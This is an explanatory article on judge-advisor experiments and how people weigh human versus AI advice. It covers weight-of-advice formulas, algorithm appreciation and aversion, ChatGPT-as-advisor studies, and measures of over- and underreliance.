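# Deciding before seeing the AI's advice: the judge-advisor model and cognitive forcing functions

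## What is a judge-advisor system?

A judge-advisor system is an experimental design for studying how people use advice. The judge has to answer a question, and the advisor supplies an answer that the judge may use or ignore. In a typical trial, a student estimates the calories in a bowl of cooked rice. She types 150, then sees someone else's estimate of 163 and may change her own. She settles on 155. Her first judgment is 150 and her final judgment is 155, and researchers use the difference to measure the influence of the advice.

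The advisor does not have to be present, or even be a person. Treffenstädt (2017) points out in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* that in many experiments the "advisor" is a series of computer-generated numbers or a set of answers from earlier participants. This made it easy for later researchers to use an AI system as the advisor.

The student followed a two-step workflow, in which she recorded a judgment, saw the advice, and then had a chance to revise. In a one-step workflow, she would have seen the question and the 163 together and typed a single number. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan as soon as the doctor opens it uses a one-step workflow, but the workflow becomes two-step if the doctor has to enter a diagnosis before the mark appears.

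### Where the design comes from

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Psychologists had already studied groups and individuals extensively, but, as Treffenstädt recounts, neither literature dealt with advice. The group studies mostly looked at equal partners who reach a decision together, and the studies of individuals left other people out. When a patient consults a doctor or a manager asks her staff, several people contribute, but one of them decides and is responsible for the result. Sniezek and Buckley kept that division of roles and separated the advice from the rest of the social interaction, so that researchers could study the effect of the advice alone.

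Chang (2014), in *Is It Best to Have It All*, quotes the 1995 paper as calling for studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations", but most of the research that followed involves little social interaction. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 and described the usual laboratory procedure, in which participants answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers whether they want it or not, and revise their answers within minutes. The judge and advisor have no prior relationship and don't expect to deal with each other again. In organisations, advice may come from colleagues whom the decision maker has to face again, and the process may take months. The laboratory design is therefore suited to studying how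 people use advice once they have it, but is a poor guide to when they would ask for it.

### The weight of advice

To put a number on the student's revision, researchers compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

The student's three numbers come from an example in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022). Her weight on the advice is (155 − 150) / (163 − 150) = 5/13, or 0.38, so she moved 38% of the way from her first answer to the advisor's. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it outright. Equivalently, the student's final answer is a weighted average, with 0.38 on the advice and 0.62 on her first answer.

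This is why so many of the experiments use questions with numerical answers. According to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), typical questions are about the calories in a food, the date of a historical event or the distance between two cities, and each answer yields a weight on a continuous scale.

The formula doesn't always work. If the advisor also says 150, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, so the trial is dropped from the analysis even if the agreement made the student much more confident. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, the weight can be extreme. If the advisor had said 151 and the student still ended on 155, her weight would be 5, which isn't a sensible measure of how she used the advice. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight.

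When a question has a fixed set of answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant, there is no numerical distance between the judge's first answer and the advice to divide by, so researchers count matches instead. The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final judgment matches the advice, and the switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the judge changes to the advisor's answer. If a judge agrees with her advisor from the start in 70 of 100 cases and switches to the advisor's answer in 6 of the other 30, her agreement rate is 76% but her switch rate is 20%. Only the switch rate isolates the cases in which the advice could have changed the answer, and measuring it requires a two-step workflow that records the judge's answer before she sees the advice.

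### Egocentric discounting

The best-known finding of this research is egocentric discounting, in which judges give their own first judgment more weight than equally good advice and so revise it less than they should. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual mean weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, citing experiments from 1997 to 2009.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a mean weight of 0.39, somewhat higher than earlier estimates. Checks for publication bias suggested that some studies with low weights were missing from the literature, so the true mean may be lower. The weight was 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Even 0.48 is low, because a judge who believes the advisor knows more should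 give the advice a weight above 0.5. It is unclear from these data whether judges also respond to the actual quality of the advice, because Bailey and colleagues could code accuracy for only 35% of their results.

### How much weight is enough?

For two equally able people the best weight is one half, because averaging two independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out the case where abilities differ. They assume that the two estimates are independent and scatter around the true value without bias. Write J for the judge's error variance (her average squared error) and A for the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of her final judgment is

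(1 − w)²J + w²A

which is smallest at w = J / (J + A). With equal variances, that is 50%. If the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, it is 75%.

The formula implies that any weight above zero and below twice the best weight lowers the expected error. There is therefore no minimum weight a judge must reach to benefit from advice, and Bednarik and Schultze don't give one. The table applies the formula to three advisors and shows how much of the first judgment's error variance remains in the final judgment.

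| Weight of advice | Advisor's variance one third of the judge's | Equal variances | Advisor's variance three times the judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 62.5% | 175% |
| 1 (adopt) | 33% | 100% | 300% |

A weight of 0.25, about what the older experiments found, improves accuracy in all three columns. With an equally accurate advisor, it captures three quarters of the possible gain. Discounting the advice sacrifices much more accuracy when the advisor is much better than the judge. A weight of 0.25 then leaves 58% of the judge's error variance, while the best weight would leave 25%. With a much worse advisor, the risk is giving the advice too much weight, and a judge who gives both estimates equal weight gains nothing.

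Judges do not know J and A. They have to guess which of the two parties is better and by how much, and the 2015 analysis is mostly about what happens when they guess wrong. Suppose a judge has an equally able advisor but thinks her own error variance is only a third of his. If she weights by that belief, she gives the advice 25%. A typical mean weight is therefore what we would see if people overrated themselves threefold, though it could come about in other ways. Her weighting leaves 62.5% of the variance, compared with 50% for plain averaging and 100% for using only her own estimate. Across the cases that Bednarik and Schultze examined, weighting by a rough guess beats averaging once the two parties differ at least moderately in ability, and it beats picking one estimate in almost all of them. Averaging wins when the difference is small or hard to see.

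All of this assumes that the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and unbiased. If both tend to overestimate calories, no weighting of their answers will remove the shared part of the error.

### Decline, adopt or compromise

Judges commonly pick one estimate, though this may be a bad strategy, and the mean weight of advice doesn't show whether they are doing so. A mean of 0.3 could come from judges who all move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from a group in which 70% ignore the advice and 30% copy it. If the advisor is as able as the judges, moving 30% of the way reduces error variance by 42%, while picking one estimate doesn't reduce it at all unless the judges can tell which estimate is better.

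Real data look like a mixture of the two. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three sets of experiments and found in each that the weights cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. Their model therefore splits the revision into two stages. In the first, the judge declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise. In the second, which occurs only if she compromises, she works out how far to move. The model estimates the probabilities of the three first-stage responses separately from the size of the compromise, so an influence can affect one stage without affecting the other.

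One of the reanalysed experiments asked people to estimate distances between European capitals and varied how far the advice was from their first estimate. They gave advice less weight when it was very close to their own answer or very far from it. Close advice got less weight because of the first stage, where people who saw a number much like their own mostly kept their answer. Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage low-effort and the second high-effort. This is plausible, but the model uses only people's answers, and nobody measured effort.

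How often people use each strategy is less settled. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, as summarised by Bednarik and Schultze, judges used one of the two estimates unchanged in close to half the cases, averaged the two in about a fifth, and weighted them some other way in the rest. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covers over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Judges most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but people and studies differed widely, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised.

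### Why people discount advice

One explanation is that the judge knows why she said 150 (she pictured the bowl, she remembered a label) but knows none of the reasons behind 163. If people weight an opinion by the evidence they can find for it, they will give their own more weight. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, build on this account and describe the judge's evidence as a biased sample. A second explanation is that people think they are better than others. A third is anchoring, the pull of an early value on a later judgment. The judge starts from 150 and doesn't adjust far enough. Finally, she may want to stay consistent with the answer she has committed to.

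Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, favour the first explanation and ran three experiments that bear on all four. In the first, students estimated the calories in 20 foods. Half of them made an initial estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and gave a final one. The other half saw a letter in place of each food's name and had to base their estimate on those of six people who had known what the food was.

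The students who knew less had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the informed students, who had formed an opinion of their own. The informed students had improved on their first estimates, which were off by an average of 91 calories, but they left those estimates unchanged in just over half the cases. In a simulation by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, averaging two randomly drawn opinions gave an error of 74 calories. The informed students had six opinions, counting their own, but were only about as accurate as an average of two. They were also more confident than the students who knew less.

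In the second experiment, nobody recorded a first judgment. The informed students saw the food's name and six estimates together, a one-step workflow, and their average error was again 76, against 66 for the students who saw only a letter. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel take this as evidence against anchoring, since there was no explicit first number to anchor on. Their own suggestion that people form an estimate in their heads as soon as they know what the question is about weakens this argument, because an unspoken number might anchor as well as a typed one. Their case against commitment is better, because the questions were neutral, the students sat alone at a computer, and they earned money for accuracy. Earlier experiments had also found that judges give advice more weight when it is better and less when they know more themselves, which neither stubbornness nor vanity would predict. Treffenstädt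 likewise reads the comparative studies as favouring two other explanations, access to reasons and felt superiority, over anchoring.

The students were not experts on calories, and their advisors were much like them. A judge who knows more than her advisors would lose the best estimate available if she ignored her own, so ignorance is not generally an advantage.

### The two uses of a first judgment

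Researchers ask for a first judgment in these experiments so that they can calculate the weight of advice or the switch rate. With only a final answer, they couldn't tell whether the advice had influenced it. Asking for a first judgment may also change what the judge does next. In the calorie experiments, though, final errors were nearly the same whether or not students had typed an estimate first, which suggests that having an opinion matters more than recording it. But this comparison is between two separate experiments, and students were not randomly assigned to one workflow or the other.

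Designers of AI decision aids later adopted the same step, having people commit to an answer before the AI's advice appears, in the hope that they will think about the advice before accepting it. Used this way, the step is one kind of cognitive forcing function. The psychologists saw a judge who clung to her first answer as wasting good information, but the same reluctance protects her when the advice is bad, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A fall in the average weight of advice is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because people may have become better at spotting wrong advice or may only have become less willing to change their answers.

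## Do people weigh AI advice as they weigh human advice?

To study AI advice with the judge-advisor design, researchers keep the same trial and often change only the stated source of the advice. Half the participants read that the advice came from other people, and half read that it came from an algorithm. Because the advice itself is the same for everyone, any difference in the weight of advice must come from what people assume about the source.

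An average of many people's guesses can truthfully be described as advice from people or as advice from an algorithm, since computing an average is a very simple algorithm. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used such averages as the advice and compared the two labels on several tasks.

### Algorithm appreciation

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Participants who read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate moved 45% of the way towards it on average, while those who read that it was the average guess of earlier participants moved 30%. Average confidence rose from 71 to 80 on a 100-point scale in the algorithm group, and from 71 to 75 in the other group.

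People might expect a calculation to be good at guessing a weight, so Logg and colleagues then tested more subjective questions. Participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs or predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date. The last row of the table shows a repeat of the photograph task with another sample and a slightly different description of the human advisor.

| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
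|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight from a photograph, repeated | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The algorithm label added between 0.12 and 0.16 in every row. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of decision making, to predict the matchmaking result. On average, the researchers expected the figure to be 0.14 higher with the human label than with the algorithm label, but it was about 0.11 lower.

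People gave the algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, but they still discounted it. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned how the advice was produced. The human advice was the guess of one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm's advice used all 314 guesses. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. If errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 for one equally able person and almost 1 for the average of 314 such people. Participants therefore underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

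### Algorithm aversion

An earlier study gave the researchers a reason for their wrong prediction. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's estimates and human ones, either their own or another participant's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of the human's mistakes. Participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that the study found aversion in people who had seen an algorithm err, although later authors often cited it as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

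So the two findings are compatible, since people may favour the algorithm at first and then rely on it less after seeing it make mistakes. In the label experiments, nobody found out whether the advice was right. That is realistic for long-range forecasts, but much less so for daily use of an AI tool, where people see it fail. It is unclear how long the loss of trust lasts, because Logg and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Dijkstra (1999) in which people kept preferring a computer's advice after it had erred.

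People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In another of the 2019 experiments, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before estimating how US states rank by number of departing air passengers. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore attachment to one's own opinion, which also produces egocentric discounting of human advice.

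These participants chose before making any estimate, and two thirds were willing to let the algorithm answer for them. Participants who had already typed a number moved at most halfway toward the advice. The tasks and measures differ too much for this comparison to test the effect of deciding first, but it is consistent with the idea that people trust an algorithm over themselves more readily when they have no answer of their own to defend.

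Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 70 people who worked in US national security and to 301 lay participants. The lay participants again gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals gave it little weight under either label. When the advice carried the algorithm label, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants'. This comparison rests on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men.

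### Whether to use advice, and how far to move

The algorithm label might lead more people to revise their judgments, or it might lead the same people to revise them more. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues' *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022) used a two-stage model much like Himmelstein and Budescu's to find out which stage the label affects.

Over 1,100 crowdworkers took part in the experiments. Each question had two possible answers, such as Renaissance or Baroque for a painting, and participants responded on a slider that ran from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other. The slider records each response as a number, so a weight of advice can be computed even for a two-way question. The advice was the average response of about 50 earlier participants, shown with an icon of either a person or a computer. Everyone read that the advisor was 80% accurate.

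Vodrahalli and colleagues call their account the activation-integration model. In the activation stage, the judge decides whether to use the advice. The researchers counted her as activated if she moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length. Only activated judges reach the integration stage, where they decide how far to move the slider. The table shows the share of responses that were activated under each label.

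| Task | Source that participants thought would do better | Activated, AI label | Activated, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City shown in a photograph | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Income from census data | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm in Reddit posts | Humans | 34.0% | 39.8% |

On three of the four tasks, more people changed their answers when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI; on sarcasm, more did so when it was labelled as human. Among those who changed their answers, the label made no significant difference to how far they moved on any task. The direction of the label's effect on whether people moved matched what participants believed about each task. In a regression that included both belief and label, belief in the source predicted whether people changed their answers (coefficient 0.24 ± 0.06), while the label added little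 beyond that (0.16 ± 0.13). On this account, people's response to AI advice depends on whether they think a machine would be good at that kind of question.

In a follow-up on the painting task, Vodrahalli and colleagues told some participants that the advisor was 65% or 95% accurate, without changing the advice. At 65% there was no link between belief and activation, and at 95% the estimated link ran in the opposite direction. Belief accounts for the pattern across the four original tasks, but it may matter less, or differently, once people have other information about the advisor's ability.

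Judges' confidence influenced them more than the label did. Judges who were surer of their first judgment were less likely to change it, and they changed it less when they did.

A smaller experiment used the same procedure with 37 dermatologists, who decided from an image whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a real image classifier, again labeled as either AI or human. The dermatologists changed their answers in 29.7% of cases with the AI label and 29.8% with the human label, and accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

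### ChatGPT as the advisor

Those crowdworker experiments isolated the effect of the label by relabelling averages, but none of their participants received advice that an AI system had produced. Fu and Hanaki (2024, last revised February 2026) used real output from GPT-4 in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 short Japanese news articles. Some were human-written, some came from an older language model (GPT-2), and the rest began with human text and continued with machine text. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw either GPT-4's estimate or another student's, and estimated again.

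In the main experiment, with 87 students, the mean weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for peers. The advice was almost equally accurate, with an average error of 27.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 28.1 for peers. The students' own first judgments were off by about 29 points, and answering 50% every time would have been off by 39.7. If the errors were independent, the right weight for either advisor would have been about one half, which would mean the students slightly overweighted ChatGPT and clearly underweighted their peers.

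Final errors fell by 3.1 points with ChatGPT's advice and by 1.4 points with peers' advice. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger gain mainly to the higher quality of ChatGPT's advice, but the average gap in quality, 0.2 points, seems too small to explain it. The greater weight students gave ChatGPT's advice would explain the gain at least as well, and so would ChatGPT's errors overlapping less with the students' own.

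The latest revision adds sessions from 2025 with 133 more students, who received advice from academic linguists, students from the earlier sessions, or ChatGPT. They gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and the earlier students' 0.322. They still relied much more on ChatGPT than on peers. But whether people rely more on ChatGPT or on experts depends on which ChatGPT group is used for comparison, because the linguists' weight was lower than ChatGPT's in the main experiment and higher than ChatGPT's in 2025. The 2025 students gave the most weight to the least accurate advisors, the linguists, who were off by 30.8 points on average and were not paid for accuracy.

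Two differences between the 2025 sessions and the main experiment could explain why the weight on ChatGPT's advice fell. The 2025 sessions came later, and students gave their opinion of AI before the task instead of after it. Fu and Hanaki lean towards changing views of AI as the explanation, and note that students' use of ChatGPT rose from 1.2 days a week in November 2023 to 2.1 in October 2024 and 3.0 in October 2025. But growing familiarity can't fully explain the pattern, because the weight of advice peaked in 2024 and then fell to a level not significantly different from that of 2023.

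Fu and Hanaki also applied the activation-integration model and found that the source affected both stages. Students were more likely to change their answers when the advice came from ChatGPT, and those who did moved further toward the advice. In the crowdworker experiments, by contrast, the label mattered only at activation. Differences in design could explain this. The Osaka students saw different numbers depending on the source, and Fu and Hanaki counted any change as activation.

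Other comparisons show no clear preference for AI. Fu and Hanaki cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which people estimating quantities did not systematically rely more on AI than on peers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight on advice was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting the final forecasts as a mixture of first judgment and advice instead gave a weight of 0.55 for both advisors. Because the method can change the weight this much, weights from different studies are hard to compare, and comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more trustworthy.

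### Several AIs at once

In an online experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026, *More Isn't Always Better*) gave judges one, three or five AI advisors. The judges read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want to meet a date again. Each advisor was right in exactly 70% of cases and gave a short explanation written by a language model. The judges' first judgments were right 64% of the time.

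People were more accurate with three advisors than with one on two of the three tasks, income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (a median of 68% against 64%). Five advisors gave no significant improvement over one on any task. This is weak evidence that larger panels don't help, because each group had only about 30 people and the five-advisor group came close to a significant gain on dating.

The size of the panel mattered less than whether its members agreed. On the income task, judges who disagreed with a panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% of the time when one advisor dissented. Unanimity made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice. Judges who were wrong switched to a correct panel's answer in 90% of cases if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split. Judges who were right kept their answer against an incorrect panel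 in only 21% of cases if it was unanimous, compared with 60% if it was split. Tsuchiya and Baba define overreliance as abandoning a correct first judgment in this way. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, but it was weaker.

It was reasonable to follow a unanimous panel, because unanimous panels were more often right. But the advisors in this experiment were decision trees (simple models that classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions) built from the same 500 training cases. Models built from the same data are likely to share some mistakes, which would make agreement among five of them weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisors. The judges could not tell from the explanations how much the advisors overlapped.

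When five advisors split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion among the judges, which is plausible because confidence tended to fall in these cases. A three-to-two majority also gives judges little information to use.

In a second study, another 88 participants saw three advisors with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly from those of the earlier group, which had plain AI advisors. However, one participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy", and on the income task, people who felt more pressure from the panel switched more often. Faces and names may affect some people without changing the average.

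### What the comparison leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments the human advisor is anonymous, as in the older laboratory studies, so the judge can't consider the advisor's motives or reputation. A judge advised by a real colleague might follow the advice to avoid conflict, or discount it because she knows what the colleague wants. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that their dermatologists would in practice get human advice from someone they know and trust. Their study found no difference between the human and AI labels, which may reflect how little the dermatologists were told about the human advisor more than how doctors regard AI.

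The Osaka experiments come closest to testing whether social ties matter. Students gave advice from peers in their own session a weight of 0.326 and advice from peers in earlier sessions 0.322, so sharing a session with the advisors made no difference. But the advice was anonymous in both cases, so students had no particular person to please or offend.

The AI advisor in these experiments is also simplified. It gives only a number or a short explanation, whereas a judge can ask a chatbot for its reasons, object to them and get a reply. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue, conversation might reduce the discounting. But it would also make the effect of the label harder to isolate, because judges would no longer all get the same advice. The chatbot's recommendation may depend on what the judge has told it, including her first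 judgment.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a charitable donation with either a language model or another person, or received no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but their donations did not differ across the three conditions. This suggests that people can prefer an advisor without being more influenced by it, though the result may not carry over to tasks that, unlike donations, have correct answers, such as estimating calories or making diagnoses. Every participant who talked to the model recognised it as one, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they had.

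## When does revising a first judgment raise accuracy?

A judge who revises her answers after seeing an AI's advice will correct some mistakes and give up some correct answers. When a question has two possible answers, we can tell whether her accuracy rises overall by counting both kinds of change. Suppose a loan officer predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay. Her first judgments are right for 67 applicants, and the AI is right for 73.

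| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgment right | 49 | 18 | 67 |
| First judgment wrong | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The advice can help her only in the 24 cases where she is wrong and the AI is right, and it can hurt her only in the 18 where she is right and the AI is wrong. In the other 58 cases they give the same answer, and the calculation assumes that she then keeps it. Write a for the share of cases where only the AI is right and b for the share where only the first judgment is right. Then

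final accuracy = first accuracy + a × (switch rate towards right advice) − b × (switch rate towards wrong advice)

Suppose the officer switches in 40% of the 24 cases where she is wrong and the advice is right, and in 25% of the 18 cases where she is right and the advice is wrong. On average she gains 9.6 right answers and loses 4.5, which leaves her with 72.1. If she becomes more willing to change her mind and the two rates rise to 60% and 45%, she gains 14.4 and loses 8.1, which leaves her with 73.3. She is more accurate even though her overreliance has also increased, since she now follows wrong advice nearly twice as often.

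The result depends on whether the officer or the AI is more accurate. If their scores are swapped, the officer is right on 73 first judgments and the AI on 67, with a = 18 cases where only the AI is right and b = 24 where only the officer is. If she switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the first group and 25% of the second, the advice raises her accuracy by 1.2 points. At switch rates of 60% and 45%, she gains and loses 10.8 right answers, so her accuracy doesn't change.

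With more than two possible answers, the judge and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Switching then doesn't change accuracy, so the formula still works as long as judges either keep their own answer or take the AI's. Numerical predictions are harder because the size of each error matters as well as the number of errors. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases and less accurate in 34%. When people's first estimate was more accurate, their predictions got worse 32% of the time after they saw the algorithm's. The advice still improved predictions overall, so the revisions that helped must have been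 more frequent or larger than those that hurt.

### Switching more and choosing better

The same formula can be rearranged to separate how readily a judge switches from how well she picks the occasions:

gain = (AI accuracy − first accuracy) × (switch rate towards wrong advice) + a × (difference between the two switch rates)

The first part is what she would gain by switching at that rate in every disagreement, whoever was right. The second part is the extra gain from switching more often when the advice is right. At rates of 40% and 25%, the loan officer's gain of 5.1 points consists of 1.5 from indiscriminate switching and 3.6 from choosing well. At 60% and 45%, the two parts are 2.7 and 3.6. The total rises because she gives way more often to an advisor who is more accurate than she is, not because she has become better at recognising wrong advice. When the AI is less accurate than she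 is, the same habit lowers her accuracy.

She would be right 73 times, like the AI, if she switched to its answer in every disagreement, and 91 times if she switched only when the AI was right. Always deferring would therefore give her a quarter of the possible improvement, and the rest depends on telling right advice from wrong.

A similar result holds for one-step workflows, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) analyse in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They consider someone who is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time and she follows 70% of its advice, she will be right in 58% of cases. Every further 10 points of compliance add 4 points of accuracy, even though she gets no better at telling right advice from wrong. Opposite changes in behaviour can also produce the same accuracy. In another of their hypothetical examples, people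 first follow half of the same AI's advice and are right half the time. One kind of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right, and another makes them follow 90%, including everything that is wrong. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

In their model, more compliance helps whenever the AI beats chance, whereas in the two-step formula, indiscriminate switching helps only if the AI beats the judge. The conditions differ because the undiscerning person in their model has no useful knowledge of her own, while the loan officer does. If the loan officer ignored the AI altogether, her answers would still match 67% of its right advice and only 33% of its wrong advice. The switch rates measure whether she can still tell right advice from wrong once she and the AI disagree.

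A measure of appropriate reliance can rise without clear evidence that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised what the paper calls appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on compliance also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

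### What it costs to reject right advice

Designers who make people decide first hope that they will reject more wrong advice. If people also reject more right advice, the balance depends on how common each kind is. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Suppose a new workflow lowers people's accuracy by x points in those cases and raises it by y points in the cases where the AI is wrong. The overall change is

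(1 − p) × y − p × x

so to break even, each point lost where the AI is right has to be repaid with p / (1 − p) points where it is wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, that is 3 points. At 92.5% it is about 12. Out of 1,000 cases, such an AI gets 925 right and 75 wrong. Losing one point on the 925 means about 9 more wrong answers, and recovering 9 answers from only 75 cases takes a rise of 12 points.

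The share of wrong advice matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers often show participants far more wrong advice than the system would normally give. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a classifier that identified fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In such a sample, a one-point gain in accuracy where the advice is wrong offsets a one-point loss where it is right. At the classifier's usual accuracy, offsetting that loss would take a gain of about 6 points. A workflow that lowered accuracy by 2 points where the advice is right and raised it by 6 where it is wrong would therefore raise overall accuracy by 2 points in the experiment but lower it by about 0.9 in ordinary use, if people behaved the same way in both. They might not, since people who see wrong advice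 in half of cases may become more suspicious than people who see it in one case out of seven.

Researchers have good reason to choose a sample in which half of the AI's advice is wrong. With an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, a participant who judges 16 cases will see about one piece of wrong advice, too little to measure how people respond to it. The switch rates from a half-and-half sample can be informative even when its overall accuracy is a poor forecast of accuracy in practice.

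The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice from the AI does ten times the harm of rejecting right advice, the break-even figure at 92.5% falls from about 12 points to 1.2. A hospital that considers missed tumours much worse than unnecessary follow-up scans might therefore accept lower accuracy, if the AI's mistakes are mostly misses.

### Measures of reliance

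Researchers summarise the same set of decisions in many ways, and the summaries can support different conclusions. The table shows the common measures for the original loan example, where the AI performs better than the person. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of them, and Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two.

| Measure | What it counts | Switch rates 40% and 25% | Switch rates 60% and 45% |
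|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final judgments, out of all cases | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| Agreement rate | Final judgments that match the advice, out of all cases | 72.1% | 80.5% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final judgments, out of all disagreements | 55.0% | 57.9% |
| Overreliance, all matches | Final judgments that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 50.0% | 63.3% |
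| Overreliance, switches only | Changes to wrong advice, out of cases where only the first judgment was right | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Underreliance | Final judgments that reject right advice, out of all right advice | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to right advice, out of cases where only the AI was right | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Relative self-reliance | First judgments kept, out of cases where only the first judgment was right | 75.0% | 55.0% |

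(That accuracy and the agreement rate are both 72.1% in the first column of figures is a coincidence.)

The agreement rate is well above the switch rate because it includes the 58 cases in which the officer and the AI agreed from the start. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found a similar gap in a real experiment. The overall agreement rate was 73%, while the switch rate among those who decided first was 35%.

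Overreliance has more than one meaning. In the table, the rate for the same behaviour is 50% or 25%, depending on whether the count includes wrong answers that the officer already held. Schoeffer and colleagues also use the word for someone who follows a larger share of the advice than is correct. By that definition, the officer slightly underrelies in the first column, where she agrees with 72.1% of the advice and 73% of it is correct, and overrelies in the second.

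*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. If we saw only the loan officer's overreliance results, we would think she had got worse. Sixteen of the 22 experiments did report accuracy, which would have shown that she improved but not why.

### Appropriate reliance

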